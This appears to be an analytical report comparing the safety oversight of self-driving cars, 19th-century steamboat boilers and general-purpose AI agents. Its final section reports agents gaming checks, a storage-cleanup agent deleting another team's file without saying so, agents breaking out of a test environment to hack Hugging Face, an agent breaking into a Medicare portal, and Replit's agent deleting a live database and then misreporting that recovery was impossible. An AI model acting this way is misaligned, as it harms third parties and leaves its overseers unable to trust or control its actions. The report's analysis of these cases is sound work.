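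The two closed cases went in Tesla's favour. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 low-speed crashes with the phone feature and no injuries. In the braking case, Tesla had updated its software in early 2022. TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026) lists 300 incident reports when the inquiry opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 so far in 2026. Some owners may have stopped complaining, but the hazard was also low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The update probably fixed much of the problem, and NHTSA took more than four years to close the case.

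### California's permits for driverless cars

California regulates driverless cars much more strictly than driver assistance. A company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test automated cars with a safety driver, a second to test them with nobody at the wheel, and a third to offer them to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether the cars may carry paying passengers. Companies that test must also report their mileage each year. Full Self-Driving in a private car needs none of these permits, because the human is legally the driver.

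Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had all the permits it needed to run a robotaxi service in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video of the crash that ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

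California took Cruise's cars off its roads 22 days after the crash, while NHTSA needed 28 months to get a software update from Tesla. One reason is that a company that must hold a permit has to keep satisfying the regulator, whereas NHTSA had to gather evidence that Autopilot was defective. The other is that Cruise owned its cars and had only a few hundred in the state, so the suspension had little effect on the public. Switching off Autopilot would have taken away a feature that two million owners had paid for.

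However, Cruise had passed every stage, and none had revealed the fault. A car pulling over after hitting someone is the kind of rare failure that is easy to miss in testing. California's system worked here mainly because the DMV could stop the service quickly.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has the best safety record of any driverless service with published data. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's similar claim of "twelve times fewer" such crashes. Waymo chose the methods, but others can check the calculations because it has published its mileage. Comparing deaths requires far more miles, since only about 1.3 occur per 100 million miles driven on American roads.

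Waymo's cars had a good average record but also a serious fault. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a routine software release. Waymo's cars already had features to stop them from blocking buses. The release of 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, and as a result some cars wrongly concluded that they were in the way of the school bus and should move. The company gives this sequence:

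1. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September.
2. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee approved an urgent fix.
3. The fix reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November.
4. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December, when every car already had the new software.

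NHTSA had opened an inquiry in October after one incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had very likely been others. Tanya Topka, who heads the agency's defects office, later asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school bus times, as requested, and whether it would file a recall for any fix.

The violations continued, and the NTSB, a federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. That month a Waymo car also struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, which led NHTSA to open a separate investigation. In November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA was examining whether the school bus fix had been adequate in 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents the agency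 identified came after the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public.

The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and the new inquiry came almost a year later. If incidents were recorded throughout, slightly more of them would have come after the fix than before it even if the fix had cut their rate by 80%. The fix may have helped a great deal, but it didn't end the problem.

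Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but police don't issue a citation for every violation, and the first incident in Waymo's own chronology did not lead to one. The school districts' records would be a better test, because they don't depend on the police or on Waymo.

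### What a remote update adds to a recall

Remote updates can correct two million cars without service appointments. A company that owns its fleet can correct every car in under two weeks, and it can act before the legal process has begun, as Waymo did. Updates can also spread a new fault just as fast. Waymo's August release put an error in responding to school buses into thousands of cars, whereas a human driver who makes that error endangers the children at one stop.

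American law doesn't require NHTSA to approve a remedy before the maker releases it. The agency tested some updated Teslas only after the recall had begun, and Waymo validated its own fix. This is often good enough when the remedy replaces a broken part, since a mechanic can see that the new part fits and works. But when software is supposed to change how drivers behave, or how a car behaves in a rare situation, the only convincing evidence is often what happens in traffic after its release.

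Makers can produce some of that evidence by releasing updates in stages. Suppose Tesla had sent the Autopilot update to a random half of its cars six months before the rest. At the earlier rate of 216 relevant crashes a year, the cars still waiting would have had about 54 in those six months. If the update prevented half of such crashes, the updated cars would have had about 27, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. But updating every car immediately might have prevented about 27 more crashes, which is a strong objection to the delay when people are dying.

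A shorter delay would carry less risk but provide less information. Tesla's update took months to reach 90% of the cars anyway, so randomly choosing which cars received it first would have provided some of this information at little extra risk. NHTSA would still have needed prompt crash reports, the software version in each car, and the miles driven with Autopilot on. The agency gets the software version through the Standing General Order, but the order does not require the mileage, and Tesla's reports were not always prompt.

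## Steamboat boilers: a weak law and a stronger one on the same technology

Congress regulated the boilers of American steamboats in 1838 and again, with a very different law, in 1852. Two such different safety laws seldom cover the same product so close together. The boats, the rivers and the basic engine changed only gradually between the two laws.

### Why people boarded boats that might explode

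Before steam, a crew needed three months or more to haul a keelboat upstream from New Orleans to Louisville. Mashaw (2008), a legal historian, dates the first major steamboat boiler explosion to 1816, on the *Washington*. The next year the repaired boat made the same upstream trip in 25 days.

Steamboat traffic grew despite the danger. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates that travel on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, rose from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to 2.8 billion in 1860, counting passengers and crew. On its figures, someone who travelled 1,000 miles in the mid-1830s had about a 1 in 4,500 chance of dying in an explosion, a risk many travellers would accept to save weeks of travel.

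In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce listed 272 steamboat accidents in the United States, with 1,921 deaths. Explosions accounted for 103 of the accidents and 886 of the deaths.

Nobody knew why boilers exploded. In 1830, after an explosion near Memphis killed some 60 people, the House of Representatives asked the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury helped to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, in what historians regard as the first federal research grant. The budget was $1,500. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under the physicist Alexander Dallas Bache tested boilers and blew some of them up in a quarry. It found that

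- water does not split into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler and then ignite, as many engineers believed;
- water injected into overheated steam lowers the pressure, when the popular theory was that it caused explosions;
- a boiler can explode violently without any sudden rise in pressure.

The last result drew attention to the strength of the metal. If the water fell too low, the fire heated bare iron and weakened it until ordinary pressure could burst it. This was most likely at a dock, because the pumps that fed the boiler ran off the main engine and stopped when the boat did, while the fires kept burning. Most explosions did happen at or near docks.

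Bache's team also drafted a bill that would have required a minimum thickness of metal and a test at three times a boiler's working pressure. Congress left nearly all of this out of its first steamboat law.

### The act of 1838

The U.S. *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law in July 1838, three months after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed about 150 people near Cincinnati. An owner who needed an inspection asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector who was "skilled and competent". The inspector examined the boilers every six months, gave an opinion on whether they were "sound and fit for use", and collected $5 from the owner. The act set no technical standard and required no pressure test.

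Inspectors competed for these fees, and because boats travelled through many districts, owners could look for the most lenient inspector. The Senate committee found that some inspectors had issued certificates without boarding the boat, taking the master's word for its condition. The law set no penalty for this. Even an honest inspector could not detect hidden weaknesses in the iron.

One of the act's few specific rules may have made explosions more likely. It required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. But opening the valve let water boil away faster, and the act did not require anyone to keep pumping more in.

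Otherwise Congress relied on the courts. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, and in a civil suit an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner proved otherwise. These rules were severe but seldom used. The Commissioner of Patents, who reviewed the act for the Senate in 1848, found only 18 federal prosecutions in its first decade. Nine led to convictions, and six of those convicted had their penalties wholly or partly cancelled. Langlois and colleagues report 99 explosions on the western rivers alone from 1839 to 1848. Few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid.

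### The act of 1852

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger steamers.

| | 1838 | 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inspectors | A judge, at the owner's request | A judge, a customs officer and a supervising inspector, with Treasury approval |
| Who paid them | The owner, $5 a visit | The Treasury, by salary; owners' fees went to the government |
| Boiler test | An opinion on fitness | A pressure test before first use and every year |
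| Engineers and pilots | Owners had to hire competent engineers | Inspectors licensed both every year and could revoke a licence |
| After a refusal | The owner could try another inspector | No board could inspect again until the owner fixed the fault |
| False certificate | No penalty | A fine of up to $500, six months in prison, or both |

For the pressure test, inspectors filled the boiler with cold water and pumped in more. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits instead of exploding. The act allowed a working pressure of at most 110 pounds per square inch in a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron, and required a test at 165 pounds, one and a half times as much. Inspectors rated other boilers by comparison with this one. The stress in a boiler's shell is roughly

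stress = pressure × diameter ÷ (2 × thickness),

so a boiler 48 inches across, made of the same iron, could safely carry only about 96 pounds.

The test was half as demanding as the one Bache's team had proposed, and Mashaw found no scientific reason for the change. He attributes most of the improvement over 1838 to the way the new law was administered rather than to the test. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, who oversaw the local boards, heard appeals and met at least once a year to write rules. Local inspectors could visit without notice and order repairs. In early 1853 the Cincinnati board suspended the licences of pilots who had failed to sound their bells and whistles regularly in fog before a collision.

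Enforcement was sometimes lax. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained in 1853 that there were too few inspectors and that they had been "too free and easy" with owners. Experts could also back the wrong device. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) recounts that the Treasury had put the Evans safety guard on hundreds of boats by 1855. The guard used an alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn of an overheated boiler. It apparently worked badly, and resistance from steamboat engineers ended its use by the early 1860s.

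### Did the second act save lives?

The inspectors thought the act had worked. They reported 1,571 deaths on the western rivers in the five years before it and 315 in the five years after. But the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the earlier figure to adjust for this still leaves a fall of about 60%, while traffic was growing.

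Nobody at the time had the mileage data needed to calculate a death rate. Economists reconstructed it more than a century later. The table groups Langlois and colleagues' annual figures for boiler explosions on the western rivers.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–37, before federal law | 45 | 437 | 23 | 220 |
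| 1839–43, after the first act | 39 | 316 | 10 | 81 |
| 1848–52, before the second act | 69 | 899 | 8 | 106 |
| 1853–57, after the second act | 29 | 232 | 2.3 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 18 | 346 | 2.2 | 42 |

The explosion rate more than halved after the first act, but travel had been getting safer for years. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for this trend, the age of the fleet and the number of people on each boat, they found that the first act had no significant effect. After the second act, the explosion rate was about 65% lower than those factors predicted. They also tested for a similar drop starting in 1848 or 1850 and found no significant one.

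These results partly contradict the best-known history of the subject, John Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966). Burke described an unregulated industry that had failed and federal laws that gradually brought it under control. Langlois and colleagues agree that the second law helped, but find that the industry was already becoming safer. Their projection of the earlier trend implies about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The gap between projected and actual explosions shrinks from about 17 in 1853 to four in 1860, which suggests that the law mainly brought forward improvements that would have come anyway.

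New equipment may also explain part of the drop. Shortly before 1852, many boats adopted the "doctor", a pump with its own engine that kept supplying water to the boilers while the boat was docked. Glass water gauges became practical at about the same time. The law probably sped up the adoption of such equipment, because it required a steam gauge and enough water whether or not the boat was moving. Inventors obtained about 30 patents for steam gauges in the 1850s, after almost none before.

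*Not Originally Intended*, the Claremont Review of Books' review of a later book by Mashaw, argues that owners already had good reason to prevent explosions and lacked only knowledge, so the government's useful contribution was research. The research surely mattered, but the Franklin Institute had published its results in 1836. Few people on the rivers knew of its report, and the government reached many more people in 1849 by reprinting long extracts. Knowledge alone may therefore explain some of the later improvement, but it doesn't easily explain why the sharpest change came when inspections began.

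Boats exempt from the new law could provide a better test. Freight boats, ferries and tugs remained under the act of 1838, and if their explosion rate fell as far as that of passenger boats, the new inspections probably didn't cause the decline. Langlois and colleagues' figures don't separate the two groups. The inspectors asked Congress to cover the exempt vessels in 1853 and were still asking in 1860. Some owners of these boats requested inspections anyway, which suggests they found inspections useful.

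### The *Sultana*

In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded and burned on the Mississippi north of Memphis. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, more than 1,500 of the 2,300 people on board died, many of them Union soldiers returning home from Confederate prisons. That is more than two and a half times the total killed in explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860.

The boat had a certificate for only 376 passengers, and the inspection service escaped blame because the operators had ignored that limit. The government paid steamboats for each soldier they carried, which rewarded overloading. A mechanic had patched a leaking boiler at Vicksburg a few days earlier; a proper repair would have delayed the boat. Inspectors could set a passenger limit and test a boiler once a year, but neither step worked unless somebody with the power to stop the boat was present when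 it was overloaded or poorly repaired.

The act penalised overloading by letting anyone sue the owners for the fare plus $10 for each passenger above the limit. For the *Sultana*, that would have been roughly $19,000 plus fares. But a lawsuit after the voyage could not stop an overloaded boat from leaving. Congress passed further safety laws over the next few years, and in 1871 it extended licensing to steamboat masters.

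### An insurer that inspected and engineers who wrote a code

Ordinary insurance did little for safety on the rivers. The Senate committee complained in 1840 that insurance reduced the owner's risk "without abating that of the public", and by 1842 insurers had stopped covering steamboats against losses from boiler explosions. After 1852 they were more willing to insure boats that had passed the federal inspection. Private inspection became more important for factory boilers, which the steamboat laws did not cover.

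The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, had its own engineers inspect each boiler before insuring it and regularly afterwards. It could refuse or cancel cover if the owner did not make repairs. Unlike the inspectors of 1838, the company lost money when it passed a bad boiler.

Suppose a policy covers $10,000 of damage and the boiler has a 1% chance of exploding each year. The insurer expects to pay $100 a year in claims. If a $30 inspection cuts the risk to 0.4%, expected claims fall to $40 and the inspection pays for itself. A second inspection for $25 that cuts the risk to 0.2% would save the insurer only another $20, so the insurer would not pay for it. But if an explosion also does $20,000 of harm that the policy doesn't cover, the second inspection would prevent $60 of expected harm. The insurer's standard is therefore too low whenever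 much of the harm falls outside the policy.

Owners could also decline to buy insurance, and those with the worst boilers had the most reason to avoid an inspector. Hartford still recorded 365 boiler explosions in the United States in 1897.

In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts issued detailed boiler rules two years later, and Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers then faced different rules in different states. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers set up a committee in 1911 to write a common code, which it published in 1915.

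The code calculated a boiler's bursting pressure from the strength of its metal and joints, then divided it by a safety factor of five to get the allowed pressure. If the standard boiler of 1852 had iron that could bear 50,000 pounds per square inch and riveted seams 56% as strong as the plate, the code would have allowed about 67 pounds per square inch. The old act allowed 110, a safety factor of only about three.

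The engineers' society could not enforce the code. States and cities gave it legal force by adopting it, and public inspectors and insurers checked boilers against it. The society kept a standing committee to interpret and revise the code, so engineers could change a technical rule without waiting for Congress, which had taken 16 years to act on most of what Bache's team recommended.

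## General-purpose AI agents: how reliable they are and how fast they spread

The boiler code could set one safety factor because every boiler did the same job and engineers could calculate when it would burst. Nobody can set one for a general-purpose AI agent, because the same product may answer customers' emails at one company and edit a database at another, and its maker may replace the model inside it several times a year.

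### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, other software turns some of that text into actions by means of tools, which are functions such as searching the web, sending an email or running a program. Permissions determine which tools and data the agent can use. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, describe the loop of reasoning, action and observation on which most agents still run. An airline's agent might handle a refund like this:

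1. The software gives the model the customer's message, the airline's rules and a list of tools.
2. The model writes some reasoning and requests an action, such as looking up the booking.
3. The software checks that the agent has permission, runs the lookup and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.
4. The model requests another action in the light of that result. It may go round this loop dozens of times.
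5. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or cost. The airline can also make the software pause for human approval, for example before any refund above $500.

Long tasks give errors more chances to occur. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it completes about 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. This is only an illustration, because real agents correct some of their mistakes but also have problems that the calculation leaves out. Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers and found that on long tasks agents often lose track of the goal and repeat actions that have already failed. When a user leaves out a necessary detail, models tend to invent a plausible one instead of asking.

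### How agents differ from medical devices

A 510(k) review depends on the device having a stated intended use. A general-purpose agent has no single intended use, so a good record with refunds is weak evidence of how it will handle a database. The provider, which supplies the agent, may not know what tasks it is given by the deployer, the organisation using it.

Agents also change faster than most devices. The security company Gray Swan keeps a public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists new reports on five models from OpenAI and Google between 10 and 18 November 2026. Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that evidence about an agent's reliability expires when its model, tools or reference documents change. A deployer can therefore invalidate the provider's tests by connecting a new tool, and a model update from the provider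 can invalidate the deployer's own tests.

The same model's behaviour depends heavily on the set-up. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Some cheated by submitting work that passed an automated check but didn't do the task properly. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

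Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, as 34% of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. The cheating also carried over to new problems. A deployer could cause this behavior just by letting agents read each other's work, and a provider that tests one agent alone could miss it.

### Measuring reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure agents' reliability separately from their success rate. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defines twelve metrics.

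| Dimension | What the metrics compare or count | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions and costs when the agent repeats a task | Outcomes vary a lot in every model |
| Robustness (3) | Accuracy after tool faults, changes of data format and rewording of the instructions | Most models cope with faults and formats, but many stumble over rewording |
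| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score | The match has improved, but the separation has improved on only one of two benchmarks |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the commonest breach |

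Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The researchers used 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks, in which the agent serves airline customers, because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the data formats or made tools fail at random.

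The metric for consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that the agent completes 80% of the time scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. A task that it completes half the time scores 0, because nobody can guess the result of the next attempt. A task that it always completes scores 1, and so does a task that it always fails, since the user at least knows not to delegate it.

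Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts, so an ordinary benchmark gives them the same mark. The first always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and never completes the other 40, so it scores 1 for consistency. The second has a 60% chance on every task, so it scores 0.04. A company could safely give the first agent the 60 tasks it can do, but would have to check everything the second one did.

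The 15 models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The overall reliability score leaves out safety because averaging could obscure rare disasters. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

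Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from the consistency formula. An agent whose success rate on a task rises from 20% to 50% becomes more useful, but its consistency score falls from 0.36 to 0. Small gains in the score can therefore accompany large gains for users, especially on hard tasks where agents initially failed almost every time.

Two other features of the study make agents look more consistent than they are. Five attempts can never split evenly, so a task with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. Where possible, the researchers also used the setting that makes a model's output vary least, which a company might not choose.

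No current model is close to never failing on realistic work, so for now a buyer needs to know whether failures fall on tasks the buyer can recognise in advance. Some people object that separate tests of reliability are unnecessary because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this only for a model that never fails.

### Success half the time

A different measure shows much faster progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mainly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of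 Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The horizon does not measure whether the agent would succeed again on the same task. A 50% success rate can still save an office time, though it would be unacceptable in a pacemaker. Suppose a company has 100 tasks that would each take an employee 27 hours, for a total of 2,700 hours. An agent does half of them correctly, an employee spends three hours checking each result, and employees redo the 50 failures. That takes 300 + 1,350 = 1,650 hours, a saving of 1,050. The company saves time as long as each check takes less than 13.5 hours.

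Careless checking makes the saving look even bigger. If the checkers miss one failure in ten, employees redo only 45 tasks and the company appears to save 1,185 hours. But five of the 55 results it accepts are wrong, and its customers may bear the harm.

The horizon is also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, varied how METR estimates how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so early growth in horizons was easier to achieve than the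 same growth later.

Agents can handle only much shorter tasks when a higher success rate is required. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark forecasts with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. By his figures, OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Benchmark-based estimates of that task length are 33 times as long as what OpenAI observed for the same models. Some of the difference may arise because researchers give agents vague or impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses, but a deployer's staff will do that too.

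Results also vary by type of work. OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeed in 79% of checks on training runs but fail in 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). So a buyer can't infer an agent's success rate at one job from its rate at another, even within the same department.

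For the newest models, these tests provide more evidence about success than about the twelve metrics of Rabanser and colleagues. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two in the title, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can mark, but this is harder for work that needs judgment.

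### How often agents cheat

An agent that fails openly is easier to manage than one whose failure looks like success. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios, for example by tampering with the scorer or exceeding their authority. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

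| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If these rates held in a company that gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat eight times a day and Gemini 3.8 Flash 628 times. Real rates will differ, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and Vaid's experiments show that the set-up matters. The ranking is still useful to buyers. A maker's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

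Cheating can harm people outside the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites this as a prominent example of the behaviour that Gray Swan measures.

### Adoption and what buyers gain

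Most firms now use AI, but many use only chatbots or simple automation. Agents were less common until recently. In a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs was experimenting with agents. In the 2026 survey that Knowles reported, most practitioners said their organisations already used agents. But that survey covered only people who build such systems at large organisations, so the two results can't be compared to show a trend.

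Use can grow very quickly where agents suit the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers who run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Some run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. Few companies would pay that much, and OpenAI supplies its own computing power. But its researchers know the agents' faults better than almost anyone and still use them constantly. Unreliability was also the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues.

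Buyers do benefit from newer agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered one task with an easily measured result, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

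Gains on a single task can shrink before they reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% rise, coding activity per release more than doubled (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2). Some of the extra work may have improved the software without adding releases, but some probably waited for human review or was never worth doing.

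Managers see the extra activity at once, but the effect on releases takes months to measure. This helps explain why firms expand their use of agents before they know what they gain. It also means that if a regulator slows adoption, the public may lose less than one would expect from the activity figures.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose product lets people build applications by describing them. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission. It still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data.

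Lemkin noticed within about a day because he was using the application, and he recovered the data himself. Nobody had to report the event to an authority. He posted the agent's messages on social media, and within days Replit's chief executive publicly apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

That separation addresses the real weakness, which was that the software still let the agent change live data. Lemkin's ban was only a written instruction to the model. Pan and colleagues recommend turning such rules into permissions and checks that the agent cannot override.

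### Anthropic's vending machine

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while Andon Labs staff filled the shelves. It told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer. It also sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time directed payments to an account that did not exist.

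The customers were mostly Anthropic's own staff, and they often noticed a mistake the same day, but the losses took weeks to add up. Anthropic told the public in June, about two months after the trial period it described, and no regulator was involved.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, better tools and another agent as manager, and the shop stopped losing money in most weeks. But when *Wall Street Journal* reporters tried a machine in their newsroom late that year, they persuaded the agent to give its stock away. The agent had improved with ordinary customers but was still easy to manipulate deliberately. Both trials found such faults without much harm because the agent controlled little money and people were watching it.

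### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

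Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) sets out what happened next:

- In mid-August OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing its agents' earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident.
- On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments. Staff read the message the next day.
- On 15 September Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity for the government.
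- On 22 September Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details.

The agency therefore got the news after 84 days. OpenAI itself did not notice for about the first eight weeks. It then took almost four more weeks to send the email because it wanted to finish its investigation first. It later said it should have shared its early findings sooner. An American carmaker must report a severe crash within five days of learning of it, even if its investigation has barely begun. The Australian side was also slow, taking another five days to alert its own cybersecurity agency.

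EconoTimes describes the agent as a research model, so the harm came from a system OpenAI was still developing. A check before sale would have come too late to prevent the harm, and a duty to monitor products on the market might not have applied.

| | Replit | Vending machine | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | The user | Customers and the people running the trial | OpenAI |
| How soon | About a day | Often the same day | About eight weeks |
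| Who was told | The public, by the user, and then the company | The public, by Anthropic, about two months after the trial | Services Australia, by OpenAI, after 84 days |

In the first two cases, the people who dealt with the agent also saw what went wrong. Services Australia never dealt with the agent and did not know it was there. Customer complaints will miss many failures of this kind, so somebody has to examine the agent's record of its actions.

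### Failures without a rate

Nobody knows how often agents fail in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, mainly on sites that programmers use. An AI system classified 622 of them as involving destructive actions and 121 as causing severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures than mundane ones.

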